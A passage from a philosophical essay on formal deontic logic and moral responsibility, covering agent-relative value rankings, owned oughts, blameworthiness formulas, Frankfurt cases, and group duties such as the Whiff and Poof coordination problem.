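Brown constructs the ranking from choices between two outcomes, placing y at least as high as x when choosing y is permissible. The second condition then ensures any two outcomes are comparable, and the third rules out cycles. If x ranked above z, z at least as high as y, and y at least as high as x, all three would be wrong in a choice among them, which the second condition forbids.

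So the ranking is derived from the duties. Brown intends this, and claims only that right acts and best outcomes coincide, not that one explains the other. But to ground duties in values, the values must explain the duties. A defender of agent-relative rankings may reply that people have reason to care specially about what they themselves do, and that the numbers measure this concern. That would give the numbers a source other than the duties, but it would also add a premise about each agent's position that no impersonal ranking contains.

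### Promises and one's own child

Killing is an extreme case, but everyday duties have the same form. You have a duty to keep your promises, but your neighbour has no duty to make sure you do. If the value function counts every broken promise as equally bad, your neighbour has as much reason to prevent you from breaking your promise as you have to keep it.

Duties to one's own family work in the same way. Vranas (2024), in *Beyond Ought-Implies-Can*, describes two parents whose daughters have swallowed the same poison. There is only one dose of the antidote, and the official who controls it has asked each parent for a bribe of $10,000. If only one parent pays, that parent's daughter gets the antidote. Otherwise the official picks a girl at random. The parents are strangers and can't communicate. The table gives the chance that the first parent's daughter survives:

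| | Second parent pays | Second parent doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| First parent pays | 50% | 100% |
| First parent doesn't pay | 0% | 50% |

If the first parent pays, she raises her own daughter's chance of survival by 50 percentage points and lowers the other girl's by the same amount, whatever the second parent does. Exactly one girl survives in every case. Vranas thinks that each parent ought, all things considered, to pay, but that it is also obligatory, though not for anyone in particular, that neither pays. He compares the case to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

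A little arithmetic shows what the parents' duty depends on. Let a be the value of the life of a parent's own daughter, let b be the value of the other girl's life, and let each bribe cost 1. Leaving aside the unfairness of letting a bribe decide who lives, a parent who pays changes the expected value by

0.5(a − b) − 1,

whatever the other parent does. If the two lives count equally, as they must in a shared ranking that is impartial between the girls, the change is −1 and neither parent ought to pay. A parent ought to pay only if a − b is greater than 2. One might doubt that parents are ever obliged to bribe an official, but anyone who agrees with Vranas has to let each parent give her own daughter more weight.

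Consequentialists often defend partiality on impartial grounds, arguing that children generally do best if parents look after their own. That argument explains much of ordinary family life, but it doesn't justify partiality in this case, where the parents' partiality saves no one and adds two bribes.

Vranas also separates what is obligatory from what is best. Suppose the official asked the parents to donate the $10,000 to a charity they know is wasteful. It would still be best if neither paid, but a parent who paid would violate no obligation, because giving to a wasteful charity is merely a poor use of money. A value function could assign the bribe a lower value than the donation, but it doesn't specify how low an act's value must be for the act to be forbidden.

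### Doing more than duty requires

The lack of such a point also causes a problem at the top of the scale. Suppose Anne could give a kidney to a stranger, who would gain many healthy years, while Anne would lose a few weeks and run a small risk. Under a theory that requires agents to choose the best, Anne ought to donate if the best history open to her is one in which she does. Most people would say that donating is generous and that she has no duty to do it. The theory leaves no room for such acts beyond duty, except where two options tie.

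The obvious remedy, requiring only outcomes that are good enough, can break Brown's third condition. Brown's example is a theory on which an option is permissible if it produces at least 80% of the well-being that any alternative would produce. When the options produce 120, 100 and 80 units, the threshold is 96, so 100 is permissible and 80 is wrong. If 60 replaces 120, the threshold falls to 80, so 100 and 80 are both permissible. To fit the first choice, a ranking would have to place 100 above 80, but then 80 could not be permissible in the second, where 100 is still available.

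Theodore Sider proposed a theory that makes room for self-sacrifice. An option is permissible if it maximises either everybody's total well-being or the total for everybody except the agent. Suppose Anne can bring about these outcomes:

| Outcome | Anne's well-being | The stranger's well-being |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 1 | 1 |
| e₂ | 0 | 1 |
| e₃ | 1 | 0 |

If all three are available, Anne may choose e₁, which has the highest total, or e₂, which is no worse for the stranger, but she may not choose e₃. If e₁ is not available, she may choose either e₂ or e₃, because they have equal totals. Again, whether she may choose e₃ depends on something other than whether e₂ is available.

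Giving Anne her own ranking doesn't help, because these examples involve only one agent, and any fixed ranking meets the third condition if she must choose the best available outcome. We could let the ranking vary with the set of alternatives, but then it wouldn't give outcomes fixed values. It seems simpler to keep the impersonal values and change the rule for using them. The 80% theory does this by combining ordinary totals of well-being with a judgement about how much an agent may hold back, which the totals don't contain.

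### Whose duty it is

A value function can also identify the right outcome without identifying the person who has to bring it about. In Vranas's example, a company's principal accountant is responsible for getting its tax return filed by 5 pm, and her assistant is also authorised to file it. It is obligatory for her that the return be filed, but not that she file it herself.

Suppose a history is worth 1 if somebody files the return in time and 0 otherwise. For the accountant, filing dominates not filing, since it raises the value from 0 to 1 if nobody else files and doesn't lower it if somebody does. The same is true of the assistant, and of a cleaner who happens to know the password, so on Horty's definition all three ought to see to it that somebody files the return. We could exclude the cleaner by lowering the value of histories on which an unauthorised person files. But the accountant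 and the assistant would still have the same duty, even though the accountant's position in the company makes her alone responsible for the filing.

At 4:55, just as the assistant is about to file the return, the company's network crashes, and nobody can now ensure that the return is filed on time. If "ought" implies "can", it is no longer obligatory for the accountant that it be filed. But Vranas thinks it may still be obligatory that it be filed, because the tax regulation is still in force. Horty's operators can represent this as long as the network might come back by itself, since there is then still a possible history on which the assistant files in time. "It ought to be that the return is filed" can then be true even though no agent has a duty to see to it.

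Other obligations fall on nobody, even when somebody is able to act. Vranas imagines a town that bans dogs from its courthouse and makes one official solely responsible for enforcing the ban. The official dies, and the mayor hasn't yet appointed a successor. It is still obligatory that there be no dogs in the courthouse, but if a stray wanders in, nobody has an obligation to remove it. Similarly, a fire code may require every building to have an emergency exit without specifying whether the owner or the builder must provide one.

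Conversely, an ought may belong to someone other than the person who is to act. In a case that Vranas adapts from Krogh and Herrestad, an army recruiter has promised his boss that a certain man will join up, and is persuasive enough to make it happen. The man's joining is obligatory for the recruiter but not for the man himself, who has promised nothing. This is a further difficulty for the formula O[α]φ, which names the man who would join but not the recruiter who has the obligation.

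John Broome calls an ought "owned" if it belongs to somebody. In a 2002 lecture, Bernard Williams rejected the view that no oughts are owned, which he attributed to his own earlier work. Broome (2012) supports him in *Williams on Ought*. One of Broome's cases concerns a priest, Father Murphy, whose job is to baptise everybody in the parish who needs it. Colleen needs it, but it would be better for her if the holier Father O'Grady did it. Broome finds it plausible that Murphy ought to baptise her and that she ought to have O'Grady do it. If neither ought had an owner, it would be true both that Murphy ought to baptise her and that he ought not to.

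On Horty's definition these two duties can't both hold at the same moment, because Murphy can't guarantee that he baptises Colleen while she is free to go to O'Grady. But he can offer to baptise her, and he may well have a duty to offer while she has a duty to decline. These duties don't conflict, and both could come from a single ranking if it is best that he offers and she declines. So the case shows that we need to say which agent each ought belongs to, but not that the two agents need different values.

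Broome takes an owned ought to relate an agent to a proposition, such as the proposition that Colleen is baptised. Schroeder (2010), in *Ought, Agents, and Actions*, argues that the "ought" we use in advice and deliberation relates an agent to an action. Schroeder says that if Broome were right, it should make sense to ask whether you ought, in this sense, that I exercise daily. He thinks this question makes no sense at all.

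The recruiter's promise seems to be a counterexample, since he has an obligation that concerns what somebody else does. Schroeder could reply that the recruiter's real obligation is to persuade the man. Vranas anticipates this reply with a case in which he promises his mother that his son will call her today. A few seconds later the son, unaware of the promise, calls on his own initiative. Vranas has kept the promise without doing anything, so his obligation was not an obligation to act. This seems right about obligations, but it hardly affects Schroeder's claim about deliberation. Until the son calls, his father still has to decide what to do, and the answer can only be an action.

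Schroeder also argues from language that "Bill ought to kiss Lucy" can be advice to Bill, but "Lucy ought to be kissed by Bill" can't. If "ought" simply applied to the proposition that Bill kisses Lucy, the two sentences would mean the same, just as "Bill seemed to kiss Lucy" and "Lucy seemed to be kissed by Bill" do. Klimczyk (2017), in *‘Ought’, Agents and Ambiguity That Matters*, replies that Schroeder has picked out the wrong ambiguity. The important one is whether "Kate ought to write the report" requires Kate to write it herself or lets her leave an essential part of the work to somebody else. The accountant may leave the filing to her assistant, human or artificial, even though it is still her job.

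Perhaps the context of a conversation settles who "owns" an "ought", that is, which agent it applies to. According to Schroeder, Ralph Wedgwood holds that when members of a group agree that someone ought to inform the manager, the "ought" may belong to the group as a whole, even if nobody mentions the group. Schroeder objects that the sentence would then have as many meanings as there are agents who could own the "ought". The courthouse example raises a different problem for Wedgwood if he wants every "ought" of this practical kind to have an owner, because everyone in town can know that there ought to be no dogs inside and that it is nobody's job to remove them.

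Finlay and Snedegar (2014), in *One Ought Too Many*, defend a simpler theory, on which "ought" has one meaning and always applies to a proposition. To say that something ought to be the case is to say that it ought to be the case rather than certain alternatives, which the context supplies. If the alternatives are that Tom, Jack or Mary kisses Lucy, "Bill ought to kiss Lucy" is about who should kiss her. If the alternatives are that Bill hugs her or shakes her hand, the sentence can help Bill decide what to do. The passive version, "Lucy ought to be kissed by Bill", draws attention to the first set of alternatives, which explains why people rarely use it as advice. It can work as advice in the right setting, for example when a game-show host announces which contestant has to kiss Lucy.

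On Finlay and Snedegar's theory, we can do without a second meaning of "ought", but a constraint like α's would still require a second ranking. Finlay and Snedegar don't claim that a list of options is enough to give us the "ought" of deliberation. They are sympathetic to the objection that this "ought" does not pick out what is best from "the point of view of the universe", and find it plausible that the option must be best in some agent-relative sense, perhaps relative to the agent's own ends. Their theory therefore helps a consequentialist less than it may seem to, if the aim is to identify α's duty as the best of α's own options using only the shared value function and a list of those options, much as Horty does.

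## From a failed duty to responsibility for an outcome

Even if we know what every agent ought to do, whether the duties come from a shared ranking, a promise or a constraint, we still have to decide whom to blame when something goes wrong. Ramírez Abarca holds that agents are blameworthy only if they failed to comply with an obligation, and praiseworthy only if they complied with one. We can call this a bridge principle, since it connects duties with blame and praise.

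### Three claims about failed duties

Stated this way, the principle makes an agent to blame for an outcome only if the agent failed in a duty concerning that outcome. If Anne breaks her promise to call her aunt, and the aunt's roof leaks that evening, Anne has failed in a duty, but nobody would blame her for the leak. So if α is to blame for φ, α ought to have seen to it that ¬φ.

Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, also treats a failed duty as sufficient for blame. If α ought to have seen to it that φ, α is blameworthy for refraining and praiseworthy for complying. How much blame or praise α deserves depends on what α knew and intended.

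A third claim, that the failed duty explains the blame, doesn't follow from the other two. Suppose a driver's licence expired yesterday, and the value function assigns unlicensed driving such a low value that staying at home is her only optimal option. She drives anyway, carefully, and hits a child who runs into the road. Staying at home would have guaranteed that she didn't hit the child, so by Horty's truth condition she ought to have seen to it that she didn't, and she failed. If failing this duty is sufficient for blame, she is to blame for the injury. But the expired licence hardly explains why, since a licensed driver would have hit the child too.

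### Causing, knowing and intending

Ramírez Abarca builds on three categories of responsibility that Jan Broersen derived from American criminal law, where the degree of guilt depends on the offender's state of mind. Agents are causally responsible for what they bring about, informationally responsible if they do so knowingly, and motivationally responsible if they do so both knowingly and intentionally. Each category has an active form, for contributions, and a passive form, for omissions:

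| How α is responsible for φ | Formula |
|---|---|
| Actively, by causing it | [α]φ ∧ ◇[α]¬φ |
| Actively and knowingly | Kα[α]φ ∧ ◇Kα[α]¬φ |
| Actively, knowingly and intentionally | Kα[α]φ ∧ Iα[α]φ ∧ ◇Kα[α]¬φ |
| Passively, by not preventing it | φ ∧ ◇[α]¬φ |
| Passively and knowingly | φ ∧ Kα¬[α]¬φ ∧ ◇Kα[α]¬φ |
| Passively, knowingly and intentionally | φ ∧ Kα¬[α]¬φ ∧ Iα¬[α]¬φ ∧ ◇Kα[α]¬φ |

Kαφ means that α knows φ, and Iαφ means that α intends φ. Ramírez Abarca represents each of α's intentions by a set of moment-history pairs. Iαφ is true if φ holds throughout at least one of these sets. Any two of these sets overlap, so nobody intends both φ and ¬φ.

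Active causal responsibility requires that the option α chooses guarantees φ and that another of α's options guarantees ¬φ. Passive causal responsibility requires only that φ happened and that α could have prevented it. The active form implies the passive one in every category.

The clause that begins with ◇ reflects the principle of alternate possibilities, on which people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The clause is stricter, because it requires an option that would have guaranteed avoiding the outcome. Suppose Albert coasts and loses the medal. He guaranteed his defeat and could have kept his chances open, but he had no option that guaranteed a win. He is therefore responsible only for performing badly, and not for losing in any of the senses in the table.

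Ramírez Abarca calls this a policy of leniency on blameworthy agents. He concedes that some may find it too lenient, and suggests weaker clauses, such as ◇¬φ in place of ◇[α]¬φ. This works well for active responsibility, and makes Albert responsible for losing. But passive responsibility would become φ ∧ ◇¬φ, which doesn't mention the agent α. Everyone would then be passively responsible for everything that happened but was not settled.

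### Three drivers at a crossing

To show how duties turn responsibility into blame, Ramírez Abarca imagines a driver who approaches a crossing where a traffic officer is holding up a stop sign so that schoolchildren can cross. Objectively and subjectively, she ought to see to it that her car stops. She doesn't, and a tragedy follows. There are three versions:

| What happens | Her responsibility for not stopping | Degree of blame |
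|---|---|---|
| She drives on because she wants to | causal, informational and motivational | high |
| A terrorist in the car threatens to shoot her family unless she drives on | causal and informational | middle |
| A terrorist has hacked the car and swaps the functions of the brake and the accelerator just before she brakes | causal only | low |

In each version she has the same duty, so the differences in blame come from what she knew and intended. We can also hold her responsibility fixed and vary the duty, which gives four levels:

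| Objective duty? | Subjective duty? | Blame for failing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | most | driving on at the crossing |
| no | yes | less | Nikolai bets on the hidden coin and loses, when declining would have guaranteed as much as a winning bet |
| yes | no | less still | the mine rescuer blocks neither shaft and one miner dies |
| no | no | none | leaving a footprint on a busy road |

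In the last row, blame is possible only if the agent had a duty to do the opposite. Ramírez Abarca gives subjective duties more weight because agents always know they have them and can always knowingly comply. Nikolai knew that he ought to decline. The rescuer can reply that she had no subjective duty to block a shaft.

The same levels apply to praise, although the amounts of praise and blame need not match. Stopping at a crossing, for example, earns little praise. Praise also depends on the agent's state of mind. In one of Ramírez Abarca's examples, a basketball player passes the ball to the team's best shooter, as he ought to, but only because the coach has threatened to fire him. His teammates have little reason to admire him for it.

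The ranking is incomplete. Suppose Nikolai can guarantee a prize by declining to bet. In one version, he thinks declining is cowardly, bets in the hope of winning, and loses. In another, somebody forces him to walk out, which guarantees that he gets nothing. According to the table of formulas, he is intentionally but only passively responsible for losing in the first version, and actively but not intentionally responsible in the second. Ramírez Abarca leaves open in which version he deserves more blame.

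### The gambler who loses

Bartha's gambler can keep her $5 or bet it, double or nothing. She bets and loses. Let n stand for "she ends up with nothing".

- [α]n is false, because gambling also left open the history on which she wins. She is therefore not actively responsible for n.
- ◇[α]¬n is true, because declining would have guaranteed that she kept her $5. Since n is true as well, she is passively responsible for it. She also knew that she was taking the risk and could have avoided it, so her passive responsibility is informational too.
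- ⊙α¬n is false. Neither option dominates the other, so both are optimal, and gambling doesn't guarantee ¬n. The subjective ought gives the same result.

She is responsible for ending up with nothing, but she broke no duty, and by the bridge principle she deserves no blame. Most of us would agree, as long as the money was her own.

If we let the impersonal ought settle blame, we get implausible verdicts. O[α](gamble) is true, and the agent gambled knowingly and intentionally, so she would deserve the highest degree of praise for gambling. If she had kept her $5, she would have deserved the highest degree of blame. O¬n is also true, because on the best history she doesn't end up with nothing. If statements like O¬n count as well, she deserves praise for gambling but blame for ending up with nothing, which is one of the gamble's two possible results.

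If declining is worth 10, she ought to decline, and since declining guarantees ¬n, she also ought to see to it that ¬n. If she gambles and loses, she is now blameworthy for both the gamble and the loss. A second gambler who makes the same choice and wins has also failed in the duty to decline, but has no loss to answer for.

Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made this problem of moral luck famous in the 1970s. People can control whether they gamble but not how the coin lands, so it seems unfair to blame the loser more. The bridge principle doesn't force us to, because we can say that the two gamblers deserve equal blame for what they did, and that the loser is to blame for one more thing without being a worse person. Duties alone don't determine whether this amounts to more blame in total.

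### Ignorance and coercion

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen earlier held that agents should be excused for failing an obligation if they lacked the knowledge to fulfil it, as when a doctor doesn't know how to stop a patient's bleeding. But in the grading of the three drivers, the driver with the swapped pedals still receives a low degree of blame, because anyone who fails in a duty and could have complied receives at least that much. Ramírez Abarca remarks that a jury would absolve the driver or blame her very mildly, but the formulas don't allow her to be absolved.

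Her duty is also odd. She can have a subjective duty to stop only if she can stop knowingly, and Ramírez Abarca supposes that she could have used the hand brake. But she can't tell her situation from one in which the pedals work normally. The hand brake stops the car in both situations, and the brake pedal in only one. If all that matters is whether the car stops, the hand brake subjectively dominates the pedal, so she ought to have used it and knew that she ought to, which is not how any sensible driver thinks. A belief-based ought gives a better result. She thinks tampering extremely unlikely, so if the pedal normally works slightly better than the hand brake, pressing it has the higher expected value. In that case she did what she ought to have done and is fully excused.

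Other kinds of ignorance don't excuse. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) describe a doctor who gives a drug to a patient with a heart condition, and the patient dies. The doctor thought the drug was harmless, but only because he was too lazy to read the literature that warned against it. *Involuntary Consent*, a thesis on blame for involuntary acts, presents the standard response to such cases, which traces the ignorance back to an earlier voluntary fault. The doctor's earlier fault was failing to read the warning, as he ought to have done.

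With tracing, we can still claim that blame requires a failed duty, but only in a looser form. The failed duty may be an earlier one, like Anne's duty to catch her plane, whereas Ramírez Abarca's formulas evaluate duty and responsibility at the same moment. The duty may also concern something other than the outcome. The doctor had a duty to read the warning, but reading it would not have guaranteed that the patient lived, since the doctor could still have prescribed the drug.

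Coercion can affect either the duty or the blame for failing to fulfil it. If the driver's family will die unless she drives on, the histories on which she stops become much worse, and she may no longer have a duty to stop, in which case she would need no excuse for driving on. Ramírez Abarca assumes instead that the duty remains and that she drives on knowingly but without intending to.

His own logic makes this hard to maintain. According to one axiom, □Kαφ → Iαφ, α intends whatever it is settled that α knows. According to another, if α intends both φ → ψ and φ, then α intends ψ. Suppose the driver knows before she chooses that she will save her family only if she drives on. If she intends to save them, then she intends to drive on, and her blame rises to the highest degree. We could avoid this only by denying that she intends to save her family. Surely the terrible consequences of stopping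 excuse her, but the formulas for intention don't represent them.

### Outcomes that nobody could have guaranteed

In McNamara's example, a gunman shoots and hits his victim. He isn't actively responsible for the hit, because a gust of wind could have blown the bullet off course. But he is passively responsible, because he could have guaranteed a miss by not firing. The logic therefore classifies a shooting as an omission. A bystander who could certainly have knocked the gun out of his hand also satisfies the formula for passive responsibility, so the formula doesn't distinguish her from the gunman.

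A different problem arises when the agent could have reduced the risk of an outcome but not ruled it out. Suppose a doctor withholds a treatment that had a 90% chance of saving her patient, and the patient dies. She had no option that guaranteed survival, so ◇[α]¬φ is false when φ is the patient's death, and she isn't even passively responsible for it. She also had no duty to see to it that the patient survived, because she couldn't have done so. Yet if survival is all that matters, treating dominates withholding, and she failed in her duty to treat.

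Most people would blame her for the death, not only for withholding the treatment. To agree with them, we have to drop the requirement that the failed duty be about the outcome itself. It might be enough that she failed in a duty and that this made the patient's death more likely.

### Frankfurt's objection

In 1969 Harry Frankfurt attacked the principle of alternate possibilities with an example. In a familiar version, Black wants Jones to kill somebody. Black has secretly installed a device in Jones's brain that will make Jones do it if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to kill for his own reasons, and the device never operates. Jones couldn't have avoided the killing, but he seems just as much to blame as if there had been no device.

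Let d be the proposition that the victim dies. Since d is true on every open history, ◇[Jones]¬d is false, and Jones is not responsible for d in any of the six senses. Ramírez Abarca mentions Frankfurt's objection but keeps the principle.

One might think we could accept the objection by deleting the clauses that begin with ◇. But then the duty causes the same problem:

1. By the bridge principle, Jones is to blame for d only if he ought to have seen to it that ¬d.
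2. If he ought to have seen to it that ¬d, he was able to, since ⊙α¬d implies ◇[α]¬d.
3. So he is to blame for d only if he could have prevented it.

Anyone who accepts both the bridge principle and "ought implies can" must therefore accept the conclusion that Frankfurt rejected. Deleting the clauses that require Jones to have been able to do otherwise would make matters worse. Since d is settled, Horty's definition implies that Jones ought to see to it that d, so without those clauses he would deserve praise for the killing.

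A defender of the bridge principle can reply that Jones is instead to blame for deciding to kill, since he could have decided against it and ought to have. This preserves the principle for his decision, but it also implies that he is not to blame for the death, which will satisfy few people. We can blame him for the death as well if we base the blame on a failed duty concerning his conduct and a causal connection between that conduct and the outcome, as we did with the doctor who withheld treatment.

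### Braham and van Hees: a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise

*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) gives causation a central role. It holds that an agent is morally responsible for an outcome if and only if the agent chose autonomously, the agent's conduct was a causal factor in the outcome, and the agent had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

They represent choices as moves in a game and count an agent's conduct as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. McNamara's gunman passes this test. The shot and the absence of a gust were together sufficient for the hit, and the absence of a gust would not have been sufficient without the shot. The bystander's failure to intervene may also pass, so the test can still count too many people as causes.

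Braham and van Hees discuss an example of Helen Beebee's in which somebody promises to water a neighbour's plant but forgets, and the plant dies. The plant would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it, so her omission may count as a cause too. They avoid blaming her by leaving her out of the game. But we leave her out because she had no duty to water the plant, whether from a promise or anything else. We have therefore used duty to decide whose conduct to examine, although it isn't part of the three conditions.

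The word "reasonable" brings in a further normative judgement. The gambler who could have kept her $5 freely chose to gamble, and if we treat the coin as another player, her choice was a causal factor in her ending up with nothing. She had a reasonable opportunity to decline, so she is morally responsible for the result, even though she broke no duty. In the abstract of the version published in *Mind*, however, Braham and Van Hees link responsibility to a reasonable demand that the agent should have acted otherwise. Nobody could reasonably demand that the gambler keep her money, so on this wording she is not responsible. Braham and Van Hees intend to describe the structure of responsibility, not a substantive theory of it, so they leave open which demands are reasonable. A theory of duty could answer that question.

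Braham and van Hees also claim in their published paper to allocate responsibility in Frankfurt's example. According to *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), which compares several formal accounts, they require the agent to minimise the probability of causing the outcome. This suggests how Jones could be responsible. He could not have made the death less likely, but he could have made it less likely that his own decision would cause it.

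### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner: how much difference the act makes

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner replace the question of whether the agent could have prevented φ with the question of how far another act would have reduced its probability. For an act a and an alternative a′, let

δ = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′)).

They then reduce the blame if the alternative would have been costly. If c(a) is the cost of a, and N is a number larger than the cost of any available act, the blameworthiness of a for φ relative to a′ is

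δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N.

The degree of blameworthiness of a for φ is the highest value this takes for any alternative.

In one of their examples, six people will die if the agent does nothing. If he pulls a lever, five still die, and the sixth dies with probability 0.2. If pulling the lever requires no sacrifice from him and he does not pull it, his blameworthiness is 0 for each of the five deaths and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the sixth. The doctor who withheld a treatment with a 90% chance of success has a blameworthiness of 0.9 for her patient's death, although she could not have guaranteed survival.

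The cost term gives a better account of coercion. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that a person with a gun to his head acts intentionally if we count refusing as one of his options. The cost of refusing can be his excuse. For the driver whose family is at risk, suppose stopping costs 8 more than driving on and N is 10. If stopping would certainly have prevented the tragedy, her blameworthiness is (10 − 8)/10 = 0.2. With N = 100, it rises to 0.92. N sets how much allowance we make for cost, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the choice of N is somewhat subjective.

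Duty plays no explicit part in the formula, as the gamblers show. If the coin is fair and neither option has a cost, gambling increases the probability of ending up with nothing from 0 to 0.5:

| Case | Did she fail in a duty? | Is she passively responsible for having nothing? | Blameworthiness for having nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining worth 5, she loses | no | yes | 0.5 |
| Declining worth 5, she wins | no | no | 0.5 |
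| Declining worth 10, she loses | yes | yes | 0.5 |
| Declining worth 10, she wins | yes | no | 0.5 |

The last column is the same throughout because the formula depends only on prospects before the toss and ignores how good the alternative was in other respects. This removes the influence of luck, and the winner and loser differ in what their gambles caused. But the formula also gives the same result for someone who may gamble and someone who ought not to. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* points out that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't explicitly define moral responsibility. They define blameworthiness and intention and leave it to others to combine these with causation.

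We rely on duties again when we choose which probabilities to use. Suppose the unread literature put the risk of death from the drug at 30%, and that the patient would otherwise have lived. If we use the lazy doctor's own beliefs, his blameworthiness is 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say we should use the probabilities he should have had, which gives 0.3. Jones's case also depends on this choice. If the probabilities take Black's device into account, the victim was certain to die whatever Jones decided, so δ is 0. If we use the beliefs of somebody with no reason to suspect a device, δ is close to 1, and Jones is almost fully blameworthy.

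Praise requires a standard of conduct too. Bob could have shot Tom but did nothing. Compared with shooting him, doing nothing saved Tom's life, but nobody praises Bob for it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore compare a praiseworthy act only with a default act, which is usually doing nothing but may be whatever people expect of the agent. They also require that the agent intended the good outcome.

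The trolley problem shows why we can't leave duty out altogether. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander turns it onto a side track, where it kills one man. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count the bystander as fully blameworthy for that death, though they add that he didn't intend it. In Ramírez Abarca's logic, if fewer deaths are better, the bystander ought to turn the trolley, and since turning it guarantees that the man dies, he ought to see to it that the man dies. He does so knowingly. If he intends to turn the trolley and knows beforehand that this will kill the man, the axioms about intention imply that he also intends the death. He would then deserve the highest degree of praise for the death, rather than blame.

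Most people think it reasonable for the bystander to turn the trolley, and would neither blame nor praise him for the man's death. He deserves no blame because he had a duty to turn it. He deserves no praise for the death because it was only a bad side effect of doing his duty. To reach both verdicts, we have to know what he ought to do and which results gave him a reason to do it.

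## Group duties and bad outcomes no one is responsible for

The bystander at the trolley switch decides alone, but when several people decide, each can fulfil all their duties and the result can still be worse than it had to be.

### Whiff and Poof

Donald Regan published the best-known example in 1980. Two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button they can push or leave alone. They choose at the same moment, without communicating.

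| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

In the best history, Whiff and Poof both push, so it ought to be that both push. But for each of them, pushing is better if the other pushes (10 rather than 0) and worse if the other doesn't (0 rather than 6). Neither option dominates the other, so by Horty's definition neither agent has a duty to push.

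If neither pushes, they end up with 6 when they could have had 10, yet both have fulfilled all their duties. Let m stand for "the best outcome is missed". Whiff could not guarantee that both would push, so ◇[Whiff]¬m is false and he is not responsible for m in any of Ramírez Abarca's six senses. The same is true of Poof. Whiff is passively responsible for neither of them pushing, because he could have ruled that out by pushing, but only at the risk of ending up with 0.

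Other standards don't help much. If we judge each agent given what the other actually does, both did the right thing, since pushing alone would have lowered the value of the outcome from 6 to 0. Regan used the example to show that everybody can satisfy act utilitarianism while the group misses the best outcome. The Meinong/Chisholm analysis does give each agent a duty to push, but that duty remains even if the other refuses, as with Anne and Ben.

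If duties depend on expected value, what each agent ought to do depends on how likely he thinks the other is to push. If Whiff thinks Poof will push with probability p, pushing has an expected value of 10p and not pushing has an expected value of 6(1 − p), so he ought to push only if p is above 0.375. If each thinks the other is 30% likely to push, the expected values are 3 for pushing and 4.2 for not pushing. Both then have a belief-based duty not to push, and if both comply, neither pushes and they miss the best outcome.

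### What the group ought to do

Horty's definition also applies to groups. A group's options are the combinations of its members' options, and its states are the combinations of options available to everyone outside it. A group G ought to see to it that φ, written ⊙_G φ, if all its optimal options guarantee φ (again with finitely many options).

Whiff and Poof together have four options. There is nobody else, so there is only one state, and pushing both buttons dominates the other three options. As a group, they ought to see to it that both push.

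When a group contains all the agents, and their choices together leave only one history open, its optimal options are the best histories, so ⊙_G φ is true exactly when Oφ is. The impersonal ought then becomes a duty that everybody holds together. If chance also affects the outcome, the two are no longer equivalent, as in the gambler's case.

The group's duty doesn't pass down to its members. When Rick and Morty organised their party, each of them had a duty to invite A or B. As a group, they ought to invite both guests. If both invite A, each has done his duty and the group has not. Ruhr University Bochum adds a case in which the reverse happens. Rick and Morty are going to somebody else's party, and the host is satisfied (1) or not (0), depending on what they bring:

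| | Morty brings wine | Morty brings beer | Morty brings nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rick brings wine | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rick brings snacks | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rick brings nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Bringing wine is the only optimal option for both Rick and Morty, because it satisfies the host whatever the other does. But the group's duty requires only that at least one of them bring wine, or that Rick bring snacks and Morty bring beer. If they bring snacks and beer, the group does its duty although both members violate theirs.

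However, individual and group duties never conflict. If one member's part in an optimal group option is not optimal for that member, we can replace it with an optimal option that dominates it. The new part is at least as good whatever everybody else does, so the group's new option is at least as good as the old one in every state and is therefore optimal too. If we do this for each member in turn, we reach an option in which the group and all its members do their duty. At the host's party, this is the option in which both bring wine. Whiff's and Poof's individual duties are therefore compatible with the group's duty, but too weak to guarantee that the group fulfills it.

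### When nobody meets the conditions

A responsibility gap, or "responsibility void", occurs when an outcome ought not to have come about and nobody is responsible for it. (Philosophers also use "gap" for cases where a machine that is not a moral agent does harm.) In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees define a void as a combination of actions that leads to an outcome for which none of the individuals is responsible. Their account of responsibility again requires autonomy, a causal contribution and an opportunity to do otherwise. An agent has such an opportunity if some alternative would make the agent's own conduct less likely to contribute to the outcome, even if the agent does not fully control the outcome.

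Two friends arrange to meet but forget to agree on a place. Each has to choose between Grand Central Station and Café Central, and is equally likely to choose either. They choose differently. Both contribute to their failure to meet, but neither could have made it less likely by going to the other place. So nobody is responsible for it.

The case is different if neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, because both are then responsible and there is no void. By not pushing, Whiff made certain that they would miss the best outcome. If he had pushed, they would have missed it only if Poof didn't push, and Poof's choice would then have been enough by itself to cause the miss. Pushing would have reduced the probability that Whiff caused the miss from 1 to 0, and the same is true of Poof. But this result depends on treating pushing as a reasonable alternative. Braham and van Hees treat all alternatives as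 reasonable for simplicity, but since pushing risked an outcome of 0, one may well doubt that anybody could demand it.

If only one of them pushes, say Whiff, the case resembles that of the two friends. The worst outcome depends on both Whiff's push and Poof's failure to push. If each thinks the other is as likely to push as not, neither has a safer alternative, and no one is responsible for the outcome.

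Philip Pettit's cases of group decisions are more controversial. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, includes one in which a three-member committee of an employee-owned firm has to decide on a pay cut to finance new safety measures. Suppose the committee votes separately on three questions and imposes the cut only if a majority answers yes to each:

| | Is the danger serious? | Would the measures work? | Is the loss of pay bearable? | Favours the cut? |
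|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | no | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | yes | no | yes | no |
| Cleo | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | |

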